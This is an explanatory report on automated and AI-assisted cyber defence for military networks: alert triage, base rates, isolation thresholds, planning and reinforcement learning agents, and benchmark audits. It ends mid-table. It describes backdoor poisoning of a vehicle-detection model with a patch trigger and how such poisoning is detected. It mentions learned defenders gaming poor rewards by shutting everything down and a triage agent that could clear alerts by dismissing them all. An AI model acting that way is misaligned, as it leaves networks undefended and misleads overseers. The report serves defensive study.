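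Canale used a fixed rule to limit which alerts the model could close. Any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to an analyst, and the model could close others only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. With Gemini 4, the whole system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the detected attacks in three simulated networks, and 4 of 128 in three new ones. The rule could not recover attacks that the earlier stages had missed, and the system found only 17% of attacks of types excluded from tuning.

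### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of all observed events that are really attacks. On most networks it is tiny, and this makes good detectors look much better in tests than they are in use. Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them hostile, and a detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- true alerts: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8
- false alerts: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
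- chance that an alert is right: 19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed the same million records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. For two-thirds of alerts to be right, a detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000, even if it never missed an attack. Catching the last 1% of hostile events in the example would hardly raise the share of correct alerts above 2%, so any real improvement would have to come from reducing false alarms.

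Accuracy, the share of all events classified correctly, hides the problem. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate on this network. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, rejects accuracy as a measure for this reason in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Erbacher also calculated how many analysts a typical false-alarm rate would require. If a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts. Counting packets gives an extreme figure, since one connection contains many packets, but even the 1,020 alerts in the simpler example would take 85 hours of analysts' time a day.

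Attacks usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of activity on a real network. GPT-5 classified 100 alerts, half of which were real attacks, and rejected all 50 false alarms. A model that accepts 2% of false alarms as real would still have more than a one-in-three chance of rejecting all 50, but it would accept about 20 out of 1,000.

A second check on each alert would remove most false alerts. If it passes 95% of true alerts and 1% of false ones, 18.8 true and 10 false alerts remain a day, so about 65% of them are true. The check would also cause one more hostile event a day to be missed.

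The 1% rate has to hold for the first detector's thousand false alarms, which come from unusual events such as a sign-in at 3 a.m., a new program or a server restarting repeatedly. A check that does well on ordinary traffic may do much worse on these events, especially if it uses the same logs and flags the same kinds of event. The table shows what happens as the second check repeats more of the first detector's mistakes.

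| Checks | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Second check passes 1% of false alerts | 19 | 10 | 65% |
| Second check passes 10% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Second check passes 50% | 19 | 500 | 4% |

A model is a poor check on its own work. When Tsegai and colleagues had an agent review its verdicts within the same conversation, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. A separate copy of the model, acting as a judge without access to the first copy's private reasoning, overturned 31 verdicts and was right every time. But all three copies in the system read the same evidence. In a second test, the first copy searched too narrowly and found only the event that had triggered the alert. The other two agreed with it, and the system missed the attack. Checking an alert against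 different evidence is better protection than getting a second opinion on the same evidence. For example, records from the machine itself can confirm an alert based on network traffic. If there is time, a phone call to the officer whose account is involved can also confirm it.

Automatic isolation is unworkable when only 2% of alerts are real, because software that isolated a machine on every alert would make about 50 mistakes for each correct action. At 65%, a third of its actions would still be wrong, or about ten a day. To be right nine times in ten, the software would need a second check that passes only 0.2% of false alerts. Grouping alerts by machine before acting reduces the number of isolations, since the 20 hostile events may come from two intrusions. The number of mistakes a unit can tolerate depends on what it loses when each machine is isolated.

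Canale measured the trade-off between speed and coverage. When the software acted automatically on the model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32, typically in 28.7 minutes, which is about the time an average criminal needs to reach a second machine. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two hit harmless activity. That share would be higher on a real network, because the simulated company of 200 people suffered about 49 attacks a day, and a real network would have far fewer attacks but just as much unusual, harmless activity.

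### When the AI model is the target

A corrupted model leaves few traces in a machine's logs, so defenders have to examine the data and the model's answers. The cause may be bad training data, or an attacker may have tampered with the model itself, which *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) calls model poisoning.

Developers can check training data for poison before they train a model. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tried this at the Dutch research organisation TNO with models that find military vehicles in pictures. They assembled 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. To simulate an attack, they blended a small coloured square into some of the training images and labelled the objects in those images as trucks. A model trained on them should learn to detect a truck wherever the square appears, so an enemy could fix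 the square to a tank to have it identified as a truck.

The attack worked poorly. With 20% of the images poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, its success rate reached 52%, but the model then recognised unaltered images so badly that ordinary testing would probably have exposed the attack. Models trained on poisoned data often mislabelled unaltered images at the same rate as images with the square, which suggests that the wrong labels did more damage than the square.

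Liezenga and colleagues used a method called AutoDetect to find the altered images. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and averages the rebuilding error inside it. It flags the image if the highest average is above a chosen limit, such as the 95th percentile of the errors found in clean images. On the military images it scored 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen poisoned image was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. An existing patch detector scored 0.902, and a method borrowed from factory inspection scored 0.538.

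The test set contained every image twice, once clean and once with the square, so half the images were poisoned and the base-rate problem arises again. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a collection of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. These false alarms are fairly easy to handle, because developers can inspect the flagged images or discard them. They should inspect them first, though, because a clean image of a rare vehicle may also be hard to reconstruct and so be flagged.

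The method has other limits. AutoDetect needs a sample of images known to be clean, although 99 were enough for the military set. It mostly missed squares of 15 pixels or less. All the squares were digital, so the study does not show how well AutoDetect would spot one painted on a real vehicle and photographed in bad light. Liezenga and colleagues expect it to fail against poisoning that uses no patch. They also did not train a model on the cleaned data to see whether the cleaning had helped.

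Once a model is in use, staff can watch its outputs for drift, a gradual change in what it reports, but they have to choose the right measure. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of data and followed it for another eleven. It still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but the share of harmless files it flagged, which should have been 0.1%, reached 0.62% in one month. For a model that nominates targets, staff could record how often it reports each type of vehicle and how often officers reject its nominations. A sudden shift from tanks to trucks is worth investigating, though the enemy may just have sent more trucks. A model that errs only when a painted square is in view will show no drift until the enemy starts using the square.

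Comparing the model's output with a sensor it does not use can expose such an error the first time it occurs. If the model identifies a truck in a camera image and a scout reports a tank, somebody should find out why before acting on either report. Independence matters here, as it does for alerts, because two drones that take their positions from the same falsified satellite signal will agree with each other and both be wrong.

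Tracking where data came from supports all these checks. The record should show the source of each file, who changed it and which models used it. It should also include a cryptographic fingerprint, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Staff who discover a bad batch can then find every model trained on it. But the record cannot establish that the original data were true, so an image poisoned before anyone took its fingerprint will pass the check.

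### When fighting starts

A baseline learned in peacetime reflects activity in a garrison, where people work regular hours at the same desks. At the start of a war, a headquarters moves, works through the night, connects newly attached units, installs software in a hurry and copies large amounts of data. This produces late-night sessions, sign-ins while travelling, bulk file operations and clusters of failed sign-ins, all at once. Amouyal and colleagues added harmless examples of these four activities to their simulated companies to make them difficult, because the activities look like attacks.

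Results from simulated offices suggest that moderate change is manageable. A product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised fusion's false alarms from 30 to 35 a day in Canale's tests. Tripling the misleading activity in LEGION reduced the share of correct indicators only from 69% to 67%. Larger changes made detection much worse. When 300 new but harmless programs appeared on the simulated network each day, a program's newness was no longer much evidence of an attack, and fusion's detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

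If war made harmless events look suspicious ten times as often, the first detector in the earlier example would flag 1% of them instead of 0.1%. Even if the second check worked as well as before, it would leave about 100 false alerts alongside 19 true ones, so only 16% of alerts would be correct. An isolation rule that was reasonable in peacetime would then be wrong five times out of six. If hostile events also rose tenfold, 65% of alerts would again be correct, but a defender cannot count on the two rising together.

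Jamming and physical damage add symptoms that resemble an intrusion.

| Symptom | If it is an intrusion | If it is the battle | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine stops sending logs | The intruder has switched off monitoring | Jamming, a power cut or a hit | Other machines on the same link or power supply |
| Many failed sign-ins | Someone is guessing passwords | Devices are reconnecting after an outage | The list of devices that just lost their link |
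| A large transfer at night | Theft | Staff are copying data before a move | The movement order |
| A unit's position jumps | Someone is sending false reports | Interference with satellite navigation | A radio call to the unit |

An innocent explanation does not rule out an attack, because an enemy may jam a network and break into it at the same time.

Lost logs also weaken the detectors. Without records of what programs were doing on the machines, fusion found only 28% of attacks in Canale's simulation, down from 72%. A language-model agent could also dismiss a real alert if jamming delays the logs, because its searches would come back empty, and the agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied tended to dismiss alerts when that happened. Software should therefore show the agent whether a search came back empty because there was nothing to find or because the logs had not arrived.

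In peacetime, defenders can collect baselines during field exercises, and staff can tell the software about planned moves and new units. Rules that do not depend on normal behaviour remain useful, such as a rule that a printer should never open the artillery database. Defenders should also decide beforehand which logs to drop when traffic exceeds what the software can process. Canale found that letting events queue preserved every detection but delayed some by hours or days, while dropping events at random caused attacks to be missed. Discarding the least useful 14% of events lost no detections, but delays still grew if the remaining load was too heavy.

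### Signs of failing detection

An alert flood is the easiest failure to see. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, false alarms from signatures rose from about 4,600 a day to 65,000. An attacker can also cause a flood on purpose. Supervisors should compare the number of alerts with the number that staff can properly investigate, and track how long alerts wait for a first look.

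Ignored alerts are harder to notice because the queue may look tidy when analysts close alerts within seconds or switch off the rules that annoy them. Axelsson expected that if only 2% of alarms were correct, "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off", and mentions an old rule among security people that the time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. Automated triage can hide the same problem, since an agent that dismissed every alert would clear the queue but leave the network undefended. A supervisor can check for this by reopening a random sample of closed alerts and by planting harmless test attacks to see whether the analysts or the agent react.

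Where software isolates machines automatically, the clearest evidence of false alarms is the number of isolated machines that investigators later found to be healthy. For the count to be reliable, investigators have to reach a finding in every case, including those where a busy technician simply reconnected the machine. Complaints from units are a useful second source. Soldiers who keep losing working equipment are likely to move their work to devices that the software does not monitor, where an intruder would raise no alert.

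## Choosing a response

Isolation is only one way of dealing with a suspect machine. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | Cost to the mission | How easily staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Analysts' time and some bandwidth, while the attack continues | Nothing to undo |
| Plant a decoy that raises an alert when touched | Small, though staff may stumble on it | Easily |
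| Block traffic on one route | Any honest traffic on that route | In seconds, by deleting the rule |
| Revoke an account | The user loses access, as does software that signs in with the account | Quickly at a headquarters, slowly for a user in the field |
| Isolate a machine | Everything that others get from it | In seconds, but it then has to catch up on missed data |
| Restore from a clean copy | The machine during the rebuild, and work done since the copy | Only if staff saved the old contents first |
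| Fall back to an older AI model | Accuracy on anything new since then | Easily, if both versions still exist |
| Fall back to manual working | Speed, across the whole headquarters | Slowly, because staff must enter what happened in the meantime |

How much disruption a response causes depends on exactly what it does. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, count blocking a machine's traffic with other parts of the network as half as disruptive as switching the machine off. Their block does not affect local traffic, so nearby users can keep working, but an intruder can also keep attacking neighbouring machines. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, model a reset that reboots a machine, renews its passwords and changes its network address. Other machines then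 cannot reach it until they learn the new address.

Responses also differ in speed. Isolating a machine may take a few seconds, while scanning and reconfiguring the affected systems may take about half an hour, according to *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026). *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) divides a response into containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, closing the flaw and restoring service. The order of these steps matters because a defender who restores service first may destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in, and the attacker can then return the same way.

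### Responses for AI models and agents

A headquarters can also act against a suspect AI model without shutting down its server. The mildest step is to show staff a warning beside each of the model's recommendations. This causes little disruption and is quick to reverse, but a tired officer may overlook the warning, and other software that uses the model's output will not respond to it unless developers have programmed it to. Withdrawing the model stops the bad advice altogether, but staff must then do its work by hand.

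Taking away an agent's power to act may be enough to contain it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insufficient Security Incident Response* recommends disabling the agent's tools or making them read-only, requiring approval for high-impact actions and revoking the access tokens that connect it to other systems. It also advises keeping containment reversible.

Repair is more disruptive. *Defending AI Systems*, guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives options that include returning to an earlier model, purging an agent's poisoned memory and rebuilding the vector database, the index a language model uses to look up documents. Purging the memory also deletes the agent's legitimate notes, and staff cannot search the documents while the index is out of service. Practice in this area is still new, and *AI Incident Response*, from the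 US standards institute NIST, sets out plans to update the institute's incident-response guidance for attacks on AI.

### The isolation threshold

Let p be the probability that a machine is under attack, L the loss if the attack runs on, r the share of that loss that isolation would save, and C the cost of isolation. The unit pays C whether or not the attack is real. The expected losses are:

- without isolation: pL
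- with isolation: C + p(1 − r)L

Isolation is the better choice when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

**p > C ÷ (rL)**

With illustrative values of L = 100 and r = 0.8, the threshold for a planning server in barracks, where C = 10, is 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%. During an operation, when staff rely on the same server from minute to minute and C = 60, the threshold is 75%. If C were above 80, isolation would not be worthwhile even if the attack were certain.

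In the detection example above, an alert from a single detector had a 2% chance of being right, which is too low to isolate the server in either case. After a second check the chance was 65%, which is enough to isolate the server in barracks but not during an operation.

An operation usually raises L as well as C, and if L doubled to 200, the mid-operation threshold would fall to 37.5%. Delay reduces r, because isolating a machine prevents little harm once the intruder has moved on. If r fell to 0.2, the threshold in barracks would rise from 12.5% to 50%, so isolating a machine late requires stronger evidence than isolating it early.

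A milder option raises the threshold for isolation above the 75% that applies when isolation is the only response available. Suppose that in mid-operation the defender could block one route, which would do 15 units of harm and prevent 30% of the loss. Blocking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 15 ÷ 30 = 50%. Isolation does 45 more units of harm than blocking and prevents another 50% of the loss, so it is better than blocking only when p exceeds 45 ÷ 50 = 90%.

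The same basic rule applies when the defender watches a machine over time. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves, for a model in which the defender can act only once, that it is optimal to act when the probability of an intrusion passes a fixed threshold. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), if the defender has several responses, the threshold stays the same or rises as they are used up. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) studies machines that the defender also restores on a schedule, and finds that the threshold rises as the next scheduled restoration approaches. That proof assumes, among other things, that serious alerts become more likely during an intrusion, which a careful intruder tries to prevent.

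*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) shows that, even with perfect detectors, constant countermeasures can cost more in the long run than occasional security failures.

### Playbooks

A playbook is the simplest way to put such a rule into practice, and it needs almost no computing power. It might isolate an office computer on any high-confidence alert, but do no more than block a route if the machine serves the guns. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for data poisoning, prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory or of the documents it retrieves.

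Nyberg and colleagues wrote a rule-based agent that took a defensive action whenever it detected a sign of attack. It stopped the attacker well, but it caused a lot of disruption because it responded to false alerts in the same way. A playbook's author can add exceptions for busy periods and important machines, but the rules multiply and begin to conflict.

### Planning over a partly hidden state

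A planner works out the likely consequences of each action before choosing one. It cannot see whether an intruder is on a machine, only alerts and traffic that an intruder makes more likely. It therefore keeps a running estimate of the hidden situation, picks the action with the lowest expected total cost from then on, observes the result and revises the estimate. The usual mathematical form is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, not on how the situation arose. A POMDP consists of:

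- **states** s, the possible true situations, such as "server compromised"
- **actions** d open to the defender
- **transition probabilities** T(s′ | s, d), the chance that action d in state s leads to state s′
- **observations** o, with the chance Z(o | s′, d) of seeing each one in the new state
- **costs** c(s, d) for each step, covering both the attack's damage and the response's disruption

The estimate is called the belief, b(s), and gives the probability of each state. After action d and observation o, the planner updates it with Bayes' rule:

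**b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, d) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, d) b(s) ÷ η**

The sum predicts the new state, Z adjusts the prediction for what the planner has observed, and η scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The aim is a policy that minimises the expected sum of costs over time, sometimes with less weight on later costs.

Suppose the belief that a server is compromised is 10%, and that in any minute an alert occurs with probability 60% if the server is compromised and 5% if it is clean. If the server's state does not change, one alert raises the belief to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.045) = 57%, and a second raises it to 94%. Under the illustrative thresholds above, the first alert justifies isolating the server in barracks, but isolating it during an operation would require the second. As with the second check on an alert, the 94% figure is correct only if the two alerts are independent.

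Considering later steps can change which response a defender chooses. Le and Stadler model an attack on an industrial network in which three computers control two water tanks. At each step, the defender receives a penalty of 1.5 for a computer that the attacker has broken into, 3.5 for one from which the attacker has also learned how to control the tanks, and 10 for a corrupted tank. Resetting a computer adds a penalty of 2. A rule that minimised only the current step's penalty would leave a broken-into computer alone, since 1.5 is less than 2. But waiting for two steps adds at least 3 and lets the attacker get closer to the tanks.

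Planning takes a lot of computation and data, even for this small network, which has 7,500 states and seven defensive actions. Le and Stadler estimate that measuring how the traffic looks in every combination would take about 100 million observations. They had 40,000, collected over 14 days, so they assumed that traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing at the time. When a planner fails, it has typically found a very good answer for a model that is wrong in some such way. Its advantage is that an engineer can inspect the belief, the penalties and the predicted outcomes to find which led to a bad decision.

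### Policies learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does most of the computing in advance. Le and Stadler trained a policy in a simulation of their model, and the training took about an hour on an Apple M3 Pro processor. During an attack, the trained neural network only has to turn the current belief into an action. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* that an earlier competition-winning agent chose an action in about a thousandth of a second. Training can also produce sequences of actions that no one thought to write down.

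However, they adapt poorly to change. In a standard design, the neural network's inputs and outputs are fixed to match the machines in the training network. Dudman and Bull (2025) point out in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that such an agent needs retraining whenever a machine joins or leaves. A headquarters that connects newly attached units would face this problem repeatedly. Dudman and Bull's agent instead condenses the network's state into a summary of fixed size and chooses one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A simple rule then finds the machine that fits the description. Nyberg and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by representing machines by type and by their connections to one another.

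Learned policies are also hard to inspect. A supervisor can see from Dudman and Bull's action names what the agent is doing, but not why. Nyberg and colleagues tried to train a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate one of their agents. The tree worked with particular machines, so it did not fully capture a policy meant for networks in general.

### Language-model agents and hybrids

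A language model can write commands for a particular firewall or server, rather than only choosing from a fixed list of actions. It typically fails by writing a plausible command that does not work or that cuts off legitimate users. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) used separate agents to propose, write and criticise changes to an emulated company network, and then repeated the original attack. Of the changes, 46.7% both hindered the attack and kept the network connected, compared with 10.7% when a single agent did all the work. More than half of the changes therefore failed at least one of these tests even with separate agents, which is a strong reason to test commands on a replica first. The replica has to include the applications that matter. *COHORT* checked connectivity only with a basic network signal and a web request, and a change could pass both checks while blocking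 fire missions.

Language models also need far more computing power for each decision than a small learned policy, and testing takes further time. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run locally, but their published recovery times exclude planning, running the model and testing on the replica. Those times therefore do not show how long a unit would wait for the first action. People can inspect both the commands and the model's stated reasons, but the commands are better evidence because the stated reasons may not be what led the model to choose those commands.

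| Method | Main strength | Typical failure | Computing cost | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook | Predictable and fast | Ignores circumstances its author did not foresee | Negligible | Staff can read every rule |
| Planning | Weighs later consequences | Relies on a wrong model of the network or attacker | Grows steeply with the network | Engineers can trace the calculation |
| Reinforcement learning | Fast decisions, strategies nobody wrote down | Exploits a poor reward, fails on an unfamiliar network | High in training, low in use | Actions are visible, reasons mostly are not |
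| Language model | Handles unfamiliar cases and writes specific commands | Writes plausible but harmful commands | High for each decision | Commands are readable, stated reasons unreliable |

Hybrids use each method for what it does best. In Gao and colleagues' system, a planner simulates how the attack might spread and decides which machine to recover first. The language model then proposes commands for that machine, and the system tests them on a replica of the network. The language model also identifies the attacker's methods, so if it gets them wrong, the planner simulates the wrong attack. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different design, with two learned policies, one above the other.

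In a more cautious hybrid, which appears in *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025), the decision model can only choose among playbooks. The software decides when to isolate a machine, for example, but people have written and tested the steps. This looks like the most practical starting point for a command network because the software cannot invent a destructive command. It can still choose the wrong playbook or the wrong moment, and it will have no good response to an attack that none of the playbooks fits.

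### How the reward shapes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the reward serves the same purpose as C and L in the isolation rule, because it sets a penalty for each loss and each response. Lohn and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent with no penalty for its responses. Its only goal is to keep malware off all systems, and it achieves this by turning them all off.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) examined the rewards and penalties in common training simulators. The standard reward in Yawning Titan, a simulator from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, deducts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, and adds half a point for doing nothing. They found no clear justification for the size of these numbers.

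They then trained agents with different rewards and compared the results. One of their test networks was CAGE 2, a simulated company with 13 machines, in which the attacker has to get from ordinary users' machines through more important "enterprise" machines to an operational server. The standard reward is dense, meaning that it gives or deducts points for many things along the way. At each step it deducts 0.1 for a compromised user machine and 1 for a compromised enterprise machine. It also deducts 10 for disruption of the operational server and 1 for every restoration. Restoring a user machine therefore loses the agent as many points as leaving it to the attacker for ten steps.

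The alternative, a sparse reward, gave one point for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the user network, and zero otherwise. The table gives averages for 100-step episodes.

| Event | Standard reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent restores a user machine | 16.3 | 62.9 |
| Agent restores an enterprise machine | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Attacker has privileged access to an enterprise machine | 21.8 | 1.3 |
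| Attacker has privileged access to the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Agents with the standard reward let the attacker through the low-value user machines and then fought over the high-value ones, whereas agents with the sparse reward mostly stopped the attacker at the start. Bates and colleagues conclude that designers should normally prefer sparse rewards tied to the defender's actual goal.

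The last row shows a serious drawback for a military user. With the sparse reward, the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often, which may be the one loss a commander cannot accept. The worst 5% of episodes were also worse, averaging about 3.1 compromised machines against 2.0. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might solve this, or that the best way to protect the server may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines, which they consider untenable in practice. Simply penalising disruption of the server did not work, as agents with that penalty as their only reward allowed 4.9 disruptions per episode, the most of any group. Agents also learn less from a reward that depends on a bad outcome as the defence improves, because the outcome becomes rarer.

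Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards can lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly without an explicit penalty. Their results support this only in part. In CAGE 2, total restorations fell only from 86 to 66 per 100 steps. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, agents with the same kind of sparse reward restored a machine at every step. This is harmless in a simulator where restoration is instant and disrupts nothing, but in a headquarters some machine would always be out of service. If the reward does not penalise restoration, the designer should at least limit how often the agent may restore machines.

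A supervisor can often recognise a bad reward from what the agent does:

| Behaviour | Likely fault in the reward |
|---|---|
| Isolates or switches off nearly everything | Lost service costs too little |
| Hardly acts, even during a clear attack | Responses cost too much, or damage too little |
| Keeps restoring healthy machines | Restoration is free |
| Waits until the attacker reaches important machines | Early compromise costs too little |
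| Acts the same in barracks and in mid-operation | Costs do not change with the mission |

Doing nothing is sometimes a reasonable response. In Nyberg and colleagues' tests, it scored better than any automated agent against one attacker, because the attacker took few valuable machines and the scenario placed a high value on availability. Whether inaction was the right choice depends on whether that value was right. An outside party that had helped design the network set the values by rating the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each kind of machine from 1 to 5.

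Those ratings stayed fixed during the two-hour attack, but the value of a military server may change within minutes. CAGE Challenge 4, the simulator that Dudman and Bull used, partly models such changes by dividing the mission into phases and making a different operational zone more critical in each. On a real network, operations staff would have to supply these values before each phase, because a security team cannot tell from network traffic which server the next military attack depends on.

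## Testing whether a defensive agent works

Developers cannot let an untrained agent learn by trial and error on a working headquarters network, so they train and test it elsewhere. The settings range from a software model to a live network, and more realistic tests are harder to repeat.

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: a simplified software model of a network | How the agent does over thousands of attacks under controlled conditions | Whether real machines, users and attackers behave like the model |
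| Cyber range: a real network of virtual machines built for tests | Whether real alerts reach the agent and its commands work | How it copes with users and attackers that nobody scripted |
| Exercise: people defend a test network against other people | Whether operators can work with the agent under pressure | Whether the agent made the difference, because teams are few and their skills differ |
| Live network | How much disruption the agent causes in daily use | How it copes with serious attacks, which are rare and never repeat exactly |

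### The simulator: CAGE Challenge 4

Researchers compare defensive agents trained with machine learning mostly on the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. The Technical Cooperation Programme, a research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, supports the competitions. The fourth challenge, from 2024, described by Dudman and Bull, simulates a headquarters network, a contractor's network and two deployed networks. The attacker starts in the contractor's network, which nobody defends. Five defensive agents each protect one part of the rest and see only the alerts from that part.

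An episode lasts 500 steps. Simulated users work on the machines, and some of the alerts are false. An agent can examine a machine, remove malicious software, plant a decoy, block traffic or spend five steps restoring the machine from a clean copy. The team loses points when users' work fails, users cannot reach a service or the attacker disrupts a system. If the network is undefended, the loss is about 6,600 points per episode.

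Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited the challenge in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026). They reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders whose developers had released both the code and the trained models, and got close to the published scores. KEEP lost 191 points per episode, compared with a published 194, and H-MARL Expert lost 131, compared with 130. But the audit also showed that these scores depend on several things that readers would not expect.

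One is a penalty that the reward tables in the challenge's documentation omit. The simulator deducts a point each time an agent orders a restoration, and these deductions make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. On a common set of 100 episodes, the two defenders were 51 points apart, and 40 of those points came from the penalty, because KEEP ordered about 77 restorations per episode and H-MARL about 37. Without the penalty, the same actions would have left them about 11 points apart. A commander might weigh restorations very differently.

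While an agent is busy with one action, the simulator ignores any new order without reporting an error, but it still deducts the point if the order was to restore a machine. Rice and colleagues showed this with a rule that was given information on which machines the attacker held and ordered restorations only on those. One version kept sending orders to busy agents, and the other waited until they were free. Both versions carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes, but the one that did not wait lost 327 more points, so comparing only the scores would make it look like a far worse defender.

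Chance also has a large effect on scores. KEEP's policy gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that set up the network but not the ones the agent uses, so the same agent gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variance in KEEP's episode scores to the agent's random draws and their consequences (plausible range 72% to nearly 100%), and the rest to differences in how hard the episodes were.

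KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, each would need about 1,400 episodes for that gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Making the agent always choose its most probable action doesn't solve the problem, because KEEP then lost 552 points instead of 187.

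Scores also vary between training runs. After repairing faults in KEEP's training program, Rice and colleagues retrained it three times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. The three copies lost 190, 219 and 317 points. A good published score may therefore come from a copy that happened to train well, and a unit that trains its own could get a much weaker defender.

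The choice of attacker matters most. The standard attacker follows a script and spends much of its time exploring. Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher script, Wrecker, which has the same moves but different probabilities of choosing each one. Wrecker takes control of machines faster and keeps returning to those it already holds to disrupt them. Against Wrecker, KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, roughly sixfold for each. Part of this rise reflects a more damaging attack rather than a worse defence, since an undefended network would probably have lost more too. Still, a score against the standard attacker is a poor guide to the damage a more aggressive one would do. Neither script adapts to the defender, as an attacker trained against that defender would.

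The score also does not show needless disruption. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were of machines that the attacker held just before the restoration finished, so about 42 restorations per episode were of clean machines. The figure rises to 71.6% if any machine with an outstanding alert counts as a correct target. A developer who reports that an agent's actions were "correct" should state which measure they used.

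Readers often cannot find such details. Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results from the challenge. None stated which trained copy the researchers had run, how much its results varied, how they had scored it and which attacker it had faced.

### The cyber range: machines, rules and people

In a study published in September 2026, Nyberg and colleagues tested their agents on Crate, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The test network had 37 virtual machines and imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. The earlier range tests of learned defenders that the researchers found had all used fewer than ten machines.

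An automated tool attacked the network for two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals when unopposed. Its "guided" form took the fastest route to the payroll server, while its "exploratory" form picked targets more randomly and had more techniques. Meanwhile, simulated staff sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, and an administrator occasionally logged in to other machines remotely, which can look like an intrusion.

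The defenders could switch off a machine or block its traffic with other parts of the network, and they had no command to reverse either step. Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders over 134 runs:

- one that did nothing
- a hand-written rule that acted on every sign of attack
- an RL agent that had trained in a simulator with perfect alerts
- an RL agent that had trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones

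Five people with experience analysing logs also defended the network, three against the guided attack and two against the exploratory one. They used the range's ordinary monitoring dashboard and a web form with the same two commands.

At every step, a defender received a penalty for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the defender had switched off or blocked. The software checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, so there were 240 steps in two hours. Switching off an office computer, which had an availability rating of 5, at the start would therefore have added 5 × 240 = 1,200 penalty points. The table gives average penalties with the simulated staff at work, and lower is better.

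| Defender | Guided: damage | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: damage | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| RL, perfect alerts in training | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
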